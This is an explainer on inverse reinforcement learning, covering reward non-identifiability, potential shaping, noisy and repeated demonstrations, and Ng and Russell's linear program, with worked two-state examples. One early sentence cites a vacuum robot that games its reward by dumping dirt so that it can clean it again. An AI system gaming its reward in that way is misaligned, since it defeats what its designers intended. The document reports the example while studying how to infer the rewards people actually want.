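# When simple inverse reinforcement learning methods recover rewards from demonstrations, and when they fail

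## The setting and what counts as recovering a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm is instead given the behaviour and has to infer the reward function.

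Driving is the usual example. A driver on a motorway wants to get home soon and doesn't want to hit anyone, and most decisions on the way trade a little of one for a little of the other. Plenty of people do this well, but few could write down how much weight they give each goal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify a reward function for driving well. They remark that "personal happiness" might accurately name what a driver is after, but this doesn't help an algorithm that needs a formula over the positions of cars. So engineers guess at a reward, watch the resulting behaviour and adjust the guess by hand. For a car merging onto a busy road, Arora and Doshi (2018) suggest in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a designer might give a reward of +1 for reducing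 the speed difference with the traffic and −1 for increasing it. This covers matching speeds but not how much room to keep in front and behind, so the designer has to adjust the reward again.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. On Arora and Doshi's account, he wanted computational models of human and animal behaviour, where nobody can look up the reward. He also argued that a reward function transfers better to new conditions than a rule for acting. If the environment changes slightly, for example because movement becomes noisier, the old rule may be useless while the old reward still describes the task. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) added a practical use, apprenticeship learning, which means acquiring a skill by watching someone who has it.

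In the 2010s some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, hoped to go further and use an algorithm to infer human values from a large record of human behaviour, which a machine could then maximise. The most impressive AI systems of the time were reinforcement learners, and hand-written rewards can fail badly. In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Even at the time, people saw many problems with the plan to infer values. *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal from that discussion, shares the eventual aim of understanding human goals, but points out that typical algorithms assume a finite list of situations and often don't specify how raw observations become a record of human actions.

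### The model

The simplest methods date from 2000 to 2008. Ng and Russell wrote a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software can solve) that picks a reward. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm looks for a policy that resembles the demonstrator's in the respects that affect reward. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) recasts the choice of policy as a game and solves it with the Multiplicative Weights Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL) algorithm. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) solves the same game with one linear program, LPAL.

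All of these describe the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. For the driver, a state might record the car's lane and the positions of nearby cars, and the actions might be to change lanes or stay in the current one.

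A policy π is a rule for acting: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its face value, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third. The value of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average:

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)]

where sₜ is the state at step t and E averages over the chance in the starting state, the transitions and the policy. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. Syed and Schapire ask for this only from the usual starting states, so a policy can count as optimal in their sense and still act foolishly in states it never reaches.

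The demonstrator is the agent whose behaviour the method observes. The papers call it the "expert", but it need not behave well. One of Abbeel and Ng's experts, for example, tries to hit as many cars as possible. A method receives the whole MDP except its reward function, and some record of the demonstrator's behaviour. The learned policy is the rule for acting that the method produces.

With thousands of states, a separate unknown reward for each would be hopeless to estimate from a few demonstrations. The usual remedy is to assume a short list of features, known numerical properties of a state such as speed, and to suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

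R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The designer supplies the features φ. The weights w are the unknown exchange rate. Then define the feature expectations μ(π) as the expected discounted total of each feature under a policy, μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]. Because the weights are constants, they move outside the average:

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the reward weights are, so a method can match the demonstrator's performance under the true reward without learning that reward.

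In an invented example, the reward depends on two features, speed and closeness to the nearest car, each between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. A driver in the fast lane has speed 0.9 and closeness 0.5 at every step, and a driver in the slow lane has 0.6 and 0.1. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the feature expectations are (9, 5) for the fast lane and (6, 1) for the slow lane. If the driver's true weights are 0.4 on speed and −0.6 on closeness, the discounted reward is 0.4×9 − 0.6×5 = 0.6 in the fast lane and 0.4×6 − 0.6×1 = 1.8 in the slow lane, so the driver keeps to the slow lane. An observer who sees this choice, and already knows that speed is good and closeness bad, learns only that the weight on closeness is at least three-quarters as large in size as the weight on speed.

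A finer description of a policy is its occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times it visits each state and takes each action there:

x(s,a) = E[Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)]

The symbol 1(…) equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. If rewards attach to state-action pairs, value is the sum of R(s,a)·x(s,a) over all pairs. Feature expectations summarize the visit counts x(s,a), and policies with quite different visit counts can have the same feature expectations. Syed and colleagues note the extreme case in which every state-action pair has its own feature. The feature expectations are then the same as the visit counts, and the features carry essentially no prior information about which policies are better.

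Two of the methods, the projection algorithm and MWAL, can also output a mixed policy, which picks one of several fixed policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. Its feature expectations are the average of the fixed policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of picking each one. For example, a driver who chooses a lane by a fair coin toss before setting off and then stays in it has feature expectations (7.5, 3).

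### Four standards of success

"Recovering the reward" can mean several things. From the strictest demand to the weakest:

1. The learned reward gives every state the same number as the true reward.
2. The learned reward is equivalent to the true one in every environment: whatever the transition probabilities, both rewards make the same policies optimal.
3. Both rewards make the same policies optimal in the environment where the demonstrations took place.
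4. The learned policy earns at least as much true reward there as the demonstrator's policy does.

Behaviour alone cannot determine the exact numbers in a reward function. A driver with reward weights 0.8 and −1.2 drives exactly like one with weights 0.4 and −0.6, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) repeat a point Russell made in 1998, that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Arora and Doshi explain that numerical closeness is also a poor measure of recovery, because two rewards can agree on all but a few state-action pairs and still lead to considerably different behaviour.

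Rewards can be equivalent in every environment and still differ in harmless ways. One such difference comes from potential shaping, which assigns a number to each state, then adds the discounted number of the state the agent enters to the reward and subtracts the number of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping always preserves the optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result to the full set of transformations that do so in a given task.

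Russell's argument that rewards transfer well to new situations needs something close to this second standard. In the two-lane example, a method might learn the weights 0.55 and −0.45. By day these favour the slow lane, 2.85 to 2.70, as the true weights do. At night traffic thins out, and closeness in the fast lane drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The learned weights now favour the fast lane, 3.15 to 2.85, while the true weights still favour the slow lane, 1.8 to 1.2. A driver who follows the learned weights at night therefore loses a third of the achievable value. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) include this concern in their statement of the problem, in which an agent acts for one person through a sequence of tasks and tries to limit the number in which its behaviour surprises that person. The hope of using inverse reinforcement learning for alignment requires a standard at least as strong, because a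 machine that acts on human values will meet situations in which nobody has demonstrated anything.

For a single fixed task, it would be enough for the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward in the original environment. Methods often check only that the demonstrator's policy is optimal under the learned reward, and the set of all rewards that pass this check is the feasible reward set. Passing the check does not ensure that a policy trained on the learned reward performs as well as the demonstrator. For example, a reward of zero everywhere passes because it makes every policy optimal, so a planner that maximises it may do anything. If the demonstrator's policy isn't optimal under the true reward, the true reward isn't in the feasible set.

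The weakest standard compares performance rather than rewards. Arora and Doshi object to comparing the learned policy with the demonstrator's state by state, because a policy that differs in just one crucial state can fail the whole task. They instead use the difference between the values of the two policies under the true reward, which they call inverse learning error. This error can be zero for two different policies, provided both are optimal. Computing it requires the true reward, which is usually available only in a constructed test. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulation had no specified true reward, so they could not report how well the learned drivers scored.

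### What each method needs and what it returns

The Ng-Russell program is the only one of the four methods designed to return a reward. It searches the feasible reward set and uses rules of thumb to avoid trivial answers such as a reward of zero everywhere. These rules make the answer more informative but don't guarantee that it is the true reward.

The other three methods guarantee only a policy. Abbeel and Ng say that their projection algorithm need not recover the underlying reward, even though it produces reward weights in every round and their paper has "inverse reinforcement learning" in its title. Their guarantee depends only on matching feature expectations. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay from the alignment discussion, describes the "reward function" in their max-margin version as a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator from every strategy found so far, which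 seems the better way to think of it. In MWAL, an imagined adversary chooses the weights to make the learned policy look bad. LPAL's linear program has no variable for the weights.

The inputs differ as well:

| Method | Demonstrator's behaviour | Transition probabilities | Features | Signs of the weights | Quality of the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng-Russell linear program | Full policy; a variant takes trajectories | Required for every action | Not needed for a short list of states; needed in the variants for large state spaces and for trajectories | Not needed | Optimal |
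| Projection algorithm | Trajectories | Required, or a simulator for planning | Required | Not needed | Any; the learned policy comes out about as good |
| MWAL | Trajectories, or none | Required in the basic version | Required | Required | Any |
| LPAL | Trajectories | Required | Required | Required | Any |

A trajectory records the states the demonstrator passed through and, for LPAL, the actions too. A full policy also specifies what the demonstrator would do in states they never reached, and few real demonstrators can provide one.

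Every row requires knowledge of how the world responds to actions, and for the Ng-Russell program this includes actions the demonstrator never takes. This is because the test for optimality compares the demonstrator's action in each state with every alternative, using the transition probabilities of both, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains. Syed and Schapire sketch an extension of MWAL to unknown transitions.

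Knowing the signs means knowing whether more of each feature is good or bad. MWAL and LPAL require weights that are non-negative and sum to one, so a designer who knows that closeness is bad enters it as negative closeness. If the designer doesn't know a feature's sign, they can enter both the feature and its negative, which at most doubles the number of features.

The last column matters most for anyone with human data. The Ng-Russell program assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, and this assumption is the only justification for the reward it returns. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the demonstrator is trying to maximise some weighted sum of the features, "without necessarily succeeding", and they guarantee a policy about as good as the demonstrator's, however good or bad that is. MWAL and LPAL guarantee at least that much, up to estimation error. MWAL can also run without a demonstrator,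 in which case it returns the policy that does best under the least favourable weights.

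## Why one policy fits many reward functions

Even when a demonstrator's full policy is known, many reward functions usually explain it equally well. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes all of them for an optimal demonstrator. When the reward depends only on the state, they are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities that takes a few lines to derive.

### Deriving the inequalities

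Number the states 1 to m and write the unknown reward as a column of m numbers, r. Let P* be the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, so that the entry in row i and column j is the chance of going from state i to state j in one step. Let v be the column of values, where vᵢ is the discounted reward the demonstrator collects on average from state i onwards. This is the reward in state i plus the discounted value of wherever the demonstrator lands next:

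v = r + γP*v

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP*)v = r, where I is the identity matrix. Because γ is below 1, the matrix I − γP* has an inverse, so

v = (I − γP*)⁻¹ r

The inverse equals I + γP* + γ²P*² + …. Its entry in row i and column j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j by a demonstrator who starts in state i. The formula therefore multiplies each state's reward by this number and adds up the results.

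The next step is to compare the demonstrator's action with an alternative. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, relabel the actions so that the demonstrator takes the same one in every state, which simplifies the notation without losing generality. For any other action a, let Pa be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes a. If the demonstrator takes a once, in state i, and then returns to the usual policy, it earns rᵢ now and γ(Pa v)ᵢ later. Taking the usual action instead earns rᵢ now and γ(P*v)ᵢ later. The agent receives rᵢ whichever action it takes, so rᵢ cancels, as Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show in full. The usual action is therefore at least as good when (P*v)ᵢ ≥ (Pa v)ᵢ.

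By a standard result in dynamic programming, a policy is optimal if no single deviation of this kind improves it in any state. Substituting the formula for v, the demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P* − Pa)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

where the inequality holds for each entry of the column. With m states and k actions this makes m(k − 1) inequalities, and r is the only unknown in them. The rewards that satisfy them all make up the feasible reward set. If two rewards belong to the set, so does their sum, and so does any positive multiple of either.

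The zero reward always belongs to the set, since it turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0. So does every constant reward. If every state has reward c, then every state has value c/(1 − γ), and it makes no difference where an action leads. Both sides of each inequality are then equal for every policy, so every policy is optimal.

These useless answers satisfy the inequalities because the inequalities allow ties. An observer who knows how the demonstrator chooses between tied actions can sometimes rule ties out. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider a demonstrator who takes every optimal action with positive probability. Any action this demonstrator never takes must be strictly worse, so the policy determines which actions are optimal in every state. They prove that if an optimal demonstrator breaks ties in any other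 way, the policy doesn't determine which actions are optimal. For example, a driver who always passes on the left may dislike passing on the right or may be indifferent between the two.

### A two-state example

Take a world with two states and two actions. The demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there. The other action leads to state 1, or stays in it. In matrix form, with semicolons between the rows,

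P* = [0 1; 0 1] and Pa = [1 0; 1 0]

With γ = 0.9, a demonstrator who starts in state 2 collects r₂ at every step, which adds up to 10r₂. Starting in state 1 yields r₁ once and then r₂ for ever, so

v₁ = r₁ + 9r₂ and v₂ = 10r₂

Both rows of P* − Pa are (−1, 1), so both inequalities come down to v₂ − v₁ ≥ 0. Substituting the values gives 10r₂ − r₁ − 9r₂ ≥ 0, or

r₂ ≥ r₁

We get the same condition for any other discount factor. An observer who sees an optimal demonstrator's complete policy can learn only this condition about the reward, which shows which state the demonstrator prefers but not how strongly. For example, a person with true rewards (0, 1), for whom state 1 is worthless, behaves exactly like a person with true rewards (0.9, 1), for whom state 1 is nearly as good as state 2.

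The loss is harmless as long as these are the only two states. Any reward with r₂ above r₁ is (0, 1) multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, so it gives the same optimal policy as (0, 1) whatever the transition probabilities are. The loss can cause mistakes when a third state is added. Suppose the way to state 2 closes, and a new way opens from state 1 to a third state with a reward of 0.5 per step. The person with rewards (0, 1) should take it, but the person with rewards (0.9, 1) should stay in state 1. A machine that had inferred (0, 1) from watching the second person would move them to the third state, where they would get 0.4 less reward per step.

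An added incentive has the same effect. If we add a known bonus of 0.5 for each step in state 1, the first person's totals become (0.5, 1), and they still move to state 2. The second person's totals become (1.4, 1), so they now stay in state 1.

### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

The feasible set is large partly because many changes to a reward never affect which policy is optimal. The simplest are multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant to it, though adding a constant is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if the task never ends. If the agent can end the task, a positive constant added at each step gives it a reason to delay.

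Potential shaping is less obvious. If Φ(s) is the number it gives to state s, known as the state's potential, the reward for going from s to s′ becomes

R′(s, s′) = R(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term of the next step, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount, Φ(s₀).

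The new reward can look very different from the old one. In the two-state world with true rewards (0, 1) and γ = 0.9, suppose Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 20. The shaped reward is then 18 for moving from state 1 to state 2, −1 for each step spent staying in state 2, and −19 for leaving it. Someone reading these values would conclude that the demonstrator enjoys arriving in state 2 but dislikes being there. Yet the optimal policy is unchanged, and moving from state 1 to state 2 and staying there is worth 18 − 9 = 9, the same as under the true reward.

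*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) also shows the converse, that any change to the reward other than positive scaling and potential shaping may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment. (Adding a constant is shaping with equal potentials.) In a single known environment, many more changes preserve the optimal actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) in effect gives a recipe for every reward with the same optimal actions as a given one. One assigns each state any number as its value, then sets the reward of each optimal action so that this reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals the value of the current state. For every other action, the reward is set so that this sum is less than the value of the current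 state. The shortfall can be any size, so the optimal actions don't reveal how strongly they are preferred to the others.

Rewards that depend on the next state can also vary in a way that Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. If an action can lead to several states, the reward for reaching one can rise and the reward for reaching another can fall, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward. In the two-state world, the demonstrator's action never leaves them in state 1, so a learned reward table could give that outcome −1,000 and still fit the demonstrations. If the floor then becomes slippery and one attempt in ten to leave state 1 fails, this penalty averages 100 per attempt, and a planner that uses the learned reward will never leave.

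Whether a change matters therefore depends on what happens to the reward afterwards:

| Change to the reward | Reused in the same environment | New transition probabilities | New discount factor | Another reward added on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Can mislead |
| Added constant (task never ends) | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Harmless | Can mislead | Harmless |
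| S′-redistribution | Harmless | Can mislead | Harmless | Harmless |
| Any other change that keeps the same actions optimal | Harmless | Can mislead | Can mislead | Can mislead |

The shaped two-state reward shows the problem that arises when the discount factor changes. Its potentials cancel only if the planner uses γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.95, moving to state 2 and staying there is worth 18 − 19 = −1, so the optimal plan is to stay in state 1 forever, which earns 0. Under the true reward, moving to state 2 and staying there is optimal at any discount factor above zero.

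Skalse and Abate prove general versions of both failures. They use a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong one. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, however slightly, at least two of the rewards that fit the old behaviour are at distance 1 from each other in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes in any environment where actions make a difference.

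The theorems may be less damaging to reuse than they sound, because they cover the whole set of candidate rewards and don't determine which one an algorithm will pick. The result on transition probabilities also requires rewards that depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues point out that S′-redistribution disappears when the reward depends only on the state, or on the state and action. Ng and Russell's method looks for one number per state, so it cannot return the 1,000-point charge above. It can still return (0, 1) for a person whose reward is (0.9, 1), which seems the more serious problem for moving a learned reward to a new setting.

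### A demonstrator who errs at a known rate

An optimal demonstrator conceals how much worse the rejected action was. A demonstrator who makes mistakes gives some of this away, because small mistakes are more common than costly ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, model this with a demonstrator who values unpredictability as well as reward. A known number λ sets how much. The demonstrator's chance of taking action a in state s is

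π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

where Q(s,a) is the value of taking a and then carrying on in the same noisy way, and V(s) is the value of being in s. When λ is close to zero, the demonstrator almost always picks the best action, and when λ is large they act almost at random.

In the two-state world, the same two moves are available from both states, so the difference between V(2) and V(1) is r₂ − r₁. The logarithm of the odds of choosing state 2 over state 1 is then γ(r₂ − r₁)/λ. If λ = 0.3, a person with rewards (0, 1) chooses state 2 about 95% of the time, and a person with rewards (0.9, 1) does so only about 57% of the time. An observer who counts the choices can work out how strong the preference is.

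This depends on knowing λ. A much noisier person with λ = 3 and rewards (0, 1) also chooses state 2 about 57% of the time, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether someone is indifferent or careless.

It also helped that the reward in this calculation depended only on the state. If it can depend on the action too, Cao and colleagues show that one noisy policy still fits a whole family of rewards. Choose any function v of the states, and

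f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

is a reward that produces exactly the observed policy, where T(s′|s,a) is the chance of moving to s′ and the sum runs over all next states. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. Two states with two actions each have four rewards, but the observer sees only two independent frequencies, so two numbers remain free. The terms in v are potential shaping, averaged over where the action leads. They reflect the fact that a choice reveals the sum of what the agent gets now and what it expects later, and the observer can't separate the two.

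This remaining ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only in its original environment. Skalse and Abate show that, with a noisy demonstrator of this kind, every reward that fits ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. An optimal demonstrator generally doesn't reveal this order. Skalse and colleagues explain that the order is useful in practice because reinforcement learning algorithms often miss the best policy, and it then matters whether the reward ranks suboptimal policies correctly. Skalse and Abate's result assumes that the demonstrator follows the noise model exactly, which they call unrealistic.

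A deadline can remove the remaining ambiguity about the rewards. At the last step, the demonstrator has no later steps to consider, so its choices reflect only immediate rewards and any terminal reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies a noisy demonstrator that has a fixed number of steps in a deterministic environment. In this model, the probability of a route from a given start is proportional to e raised to the route's total reward. Comparing how often the demonstrator takes two routes from the same start therefore gives the difference between their total rewards. Each comparison is a linear equation in the rewards of the individual steps, and the observer needs enough different routes to solve for all of them.

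In some environments, behaviour never reveals enough to determine the reward up to a constant. For example, an agent might have to alternate between two groups of rooms, never staying put. Leaving discounting aside, adding 1 to every reward in one group and subtracting 1 from every reward in the other changes the total by the same amount for all routes of the same length from the same start, so the behaviour doesn't change. Kim and colleagues prove that, when the agent can eventually get from any state and action to any other, forced cycles like this are the only obstacle. Without them, a long enough deadline makes it possible to determine the reward up to a constant. Letting the agent stay put in even one room is enough to break the cycle. They suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to learn what a mouse values by watching it in a maze should design the maze so that the mouse can stay where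 it is.

This positive result can fail when the environment involves chance. In a counterexample from the same paper, every action leads to a uniformly random state. One state gives 10 more reward than the others, but the agent cannot influence how often it reaches that state, so its behaviour does not reveal the difference. Cao and colleagues extend the result to environments with chance if the observer knows the final reward, every state is reachable in the same number of steps, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of state visits.

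### Watching the demonstrator in several environments

The shaped reward from the two-state world, which gives 18 points for arriving in state 2, perfectly fits a demonstrator with γ = 0.9. Under the same reward, though, a demonstrator with γ = 0.95 would stay in state 1. An observer who saw both demonstrators go to state 2 could rule out this reward.

Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem for noisy demonstrators. Suppose two demonstrators have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Either policy by itself determines the reward except for one free number per state. Because the reward is the same for both, the two policies together give one equation for each pair of state and action. If the two settings differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant. In the two-state world, any two different discount factors above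 zero are enough, even when rewards depend on the action.

When the two settings are nearly alike, the equations have a unique solution but are badly conditioned, so a small error in the estimated policies becomes a large error in the reward. Cao and colleagues flag avoiding this problem as a key practical requirement. The observer must also be sure that both demonstrators want the same thing. This is a strong assumption about two different people, and it may not hold even for the same person on two different days.

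Optimal demonstrators, too, can reveal how strong their preferences are if the observer chooses the tasks. The earlier bonus of 0.5 for staying in state 1 separated the person with rewards (0, 1) from the person with rewards (0.9, 1). Amin, Jiang and Singh build a search procedure from this kind of test in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They pick a reference state and fix its reward at zero, since only differences matter. From every other state, the person can either stay forever or move to the reference state. The observer adds a known bonus or penalty to each state's reward and watches which the person chooses. Staying shows that the state's own reward plus the adjustment is at least zero, and leaving shows that it is at most zero.

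In the two-state world, with state 2 as the reference, the second person's reward for state 1 is −0.1. With no bonus they leave, so the reward lies between −1 and 0. With a bonus of 0.5 they stay, so it lies between −0.5 and 0. A bonus of 0.25 narrows this to between −0.25 and 0. Each test halves the range. For rewards between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find every state's reward to within 0.01, however many states there are, because each demonstration tests all of them at once. The demonstrations also determine the scale of the rewards, because the sizes of the bonuses are known.

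In practice, an agent can't repeatedly redesign a person's whole environment. When the agent doesn't choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues can't guarantee that it will identify the reward. If the same task keeps recurring, the agent learns nothing new after the first demonstration, though it can copy what it saw. They instead bound the number of tasks in which the agent's policy loses more than a tolerance ε and the person responds with a demonstration.

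The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every reward still possible, and plans with the reward at its centre. A surprise shows that the true reward lies on one side of a plane through the centre, so the algorithm discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. The volume shrinks by a fixed factor each time but can't fall below a certain size, because rewards very close to the true one always remain. With d unknown reward weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of ε, there are at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) surprises. For two features and a tolerance of 0.1, in the paper's normalised units, the limit is 48. An unlucky sequence of tasks can force any algorithm into a number of surprises proportional to d log(1/ε). The person has to keep checking the agent's plans for as long as tasks arrive, because the bound doesn't specify when the next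 surprise will come.

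## Linear programming when the whole policy is known

Since many rewards fit an optimal demonstrator's policy, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes a rule for choosing one of them. Ng and Russell look for a reward under which it would cost a lot to deviate from what the demonstrator does. Other things being equal, they prefer a reward made of small numbers. Their program is

maximise Σᵢ minₐ ((P* − Pa)v)ᵢ − λ‖r‖₁

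subject to (P* − Pa)v ≥ 0 for every other action a, and |rᵢ| ≤ Rmax for every state i

Here v = (I − γP*)⁻¹r is again the column of the demonstrator's values. The minimum runs over all actions except the demonstrator's, and ‖r‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. The user chooses λ ≥ 0 and Rmax > 0.

### What each part does

The first constraint is the optimality condition, which keeps the answer in the feasible reward set.

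The first term of the objective is a sum of gaps, one for each state. The gap is the value of wherever the demonstrator's action leads minus the value of wherever the best alternative leads. A constant reward makes every gap zero, so maximising the sum avoids such useless answers whenever a better one exists. Because only the sum is maximised, the solution may have ties in some states and wide gaps in others.

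Multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies the total gap by ten, so without a limit on the size of the rewards the program would have no best answer. Ng and Russell therefore limit them to Rmax. They add the penalty λ‖r‖₁ because they prefer simple rewards. A state gets a nonzero reward only if that reward increases the total gap by more than it increases the penalty, so a larger λ tends to leave more states with zero reward.

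The penalty depends on where we set the zero point, which we can't infer from behaviour. In a grid of 25 squares with a task that never ends, a reward of 1 in one corner and 0 elsewhere leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 0 in that corner and −1 elsewhere. The first has ‖r‖₁ = 1 and the second has ‖r‖₁ = 24, so the penalty strongly favours the first. Choosing the first seems a reasonable convention for tasks with a goal, but nothing in the demonstrations supports that choice.

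Versions of the objective differ slightly. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) measures the gap between action values, Q(s,a), rather than the values of the next states. That gap is γ times the one above, so with γ = 0.9, a λ of 1.8 in that paper is equivalent to a λ of 2 here. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add up the gaps to all the alternatives instead of using only the gap to the best alternative. The sum is simpler to compute, but the program can increase it by making a terrible action look even worse, without separating the demonstrator's action from its closest rival.

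The minimum and the absolute values aren't linear, so the program must be rewritten for a standard solver. Each state i gets an auxiliary variable tᵢ, which can be no larger than the gap to each alternative action, and the objective includes Σtᵢ. Maximising the sum raises each tᵢ to the smallest of those gaps. For the penalty, each state gets a variable uᵢ with uᵢ ≥ rᵢ and uᵢ ≥ −rᵢ, and the objective subtracts λΣuᵢ. If λ is positive, maximising the objective lowers each uᵢ to |rᵢ|. The objective and constraints are then all linear. Zhu and colleagues use the same method for the gaps and leave the absolute values to CVXPY, a Python package that does this kind of rewriting automatically. With m states and k actions, they count 2mk inequality constraints.

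### The two-state answer

In the two-state world from the previous section, where the demonstrator goes to state 2 and stays there, both gaps equal r₂ − r₁. With Rmax = 1 the program is therefore to maximise

2(r₂ − r₁) − λ(|r₁| + |r₂|)

with both rewards between −1 and 1 and r₂ ≥ r₁. Raising r₂ from zero gains 2 per unit and costs λ, and so does lowering r₁ from zero. If λ is below 2, both changes are worth making all the way to the limit, and the answer is (−1, 1). If λ is above 2, neither is worth making and the answer is (0, 0). At exactly 2, every reward with r₁ ≤ 0 ≤ r₂ ties.

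A person with true rewards (0, 1) and a person with true rewards (0.9, 1) behave identically, so the program returns (−1, 1) for both. It returns the same rewards for a person who likes the two states equally and goes to state 2 out of habit. These rewards represent the strongest preference for state 2 that the bounds allow. The user chooses the bounds, and with Rmax = 100 the program would return (−100, 100).

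### Choosing λ

The jump from (−1, 1) to (0, 0) happens in larger problems too. Doubling every reward doubles both the total gap and the penalty, and the optimality condition still holds. If a reward scores above zero, scaling it up raises the score until one of its entries reaches Rmax. The zero reward is optimal if no reward scores above zero. The solution switches to zero at the λ that equals the largest ratio of total gap to ‖r‖₁ for any reward in the feasible set. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same switch and suggests a λ just below it, because this gives the simplest reward that isn't zero everywhere.

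Zhu and colleagues derive a general formula. Write J(r) for minus the total gap. At r = 0 this function may have a kink, so it can have many slopes there, each a list of m numbers. The set of these slopes is the subdifferential ∂J(0). Then

λmax = min ‖z‖∞ over all z in ∂J(0)

where ‖z‖∞ is the largest absolute value in the list z. They prove that the zero reward is optimal whenever λ is at least λmax. The proof is short. Zero minimises J(r) + λ‖r‖₁ if some slope of J at zero can cancel a slope of the penalty, and the slopes of the penalty at zero are exactly the lists whose entries all lie between −λ and λ. In the two-state world J has only one slope, (2, −2), so λmax = 2, as above. The formula leaves out the optimality condition, and since that condition only removes candidates, the program may switch to zero at a smaller λ than the formula gives.

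In practice they find the switch by bisection, starting from a range of λ that contains it and solving the program at the midpoint. If the best score is zero, they continue with the lower half of the range, and otherwise with the upper half. Slides for a talk on this work, *Reinforcement Learning Journal Club* (2025), suggest setting λ equal to λmax to find the simplest reward. By the slides' own theorem, a zero reward is already optimal at λmax, so it is safer to use a value just below it, as the bisection does.

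The simplest reward can still be a poor description of what someone wants. Suppose the example has a third state, and the person can go from any state to any of the three but always goes to state 3. Each of the three gaps is then r₃ minus the larger of r₁ and r₂. With Rmax = 1, the program returns (−1, −1, 1) for λ below 1.5, (0, 0, 1) for λ between 1.5 and 3, and zero above that. If the true rewards are (0, 0.9, 1), both nonzero answers miss that state 2 is nearly as good as state 3, because they give states 1 and 2 the same reward. If state 3 closes, a planner that uses either answer is indifferent between states 1 and 2, and might choose state 1, where the person gets 0 per step instead of 0.9.

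These answers contain only extreme values because this program, like other linear programs, has a best solution at a corner if it has a best solution at all. The corners are those of the region formed by the constraints and the kinks of the penalty. At a corner, each reward is Rmax, −Rmax or zero, unless a tie between two actions fixes it somewhere in between. An intermediate reward is therefore evidence of a tie, not of a moderate preference. Changing Rmax rescales the whole solution but, as Zhu and colleagues point out, does not change which states get a nonzero reward.

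### Large state spaces

For large state spaces, Ng and Russell's second algorithm builds the reward from d features, so the program only has to find their weights, α₁ to α_d.

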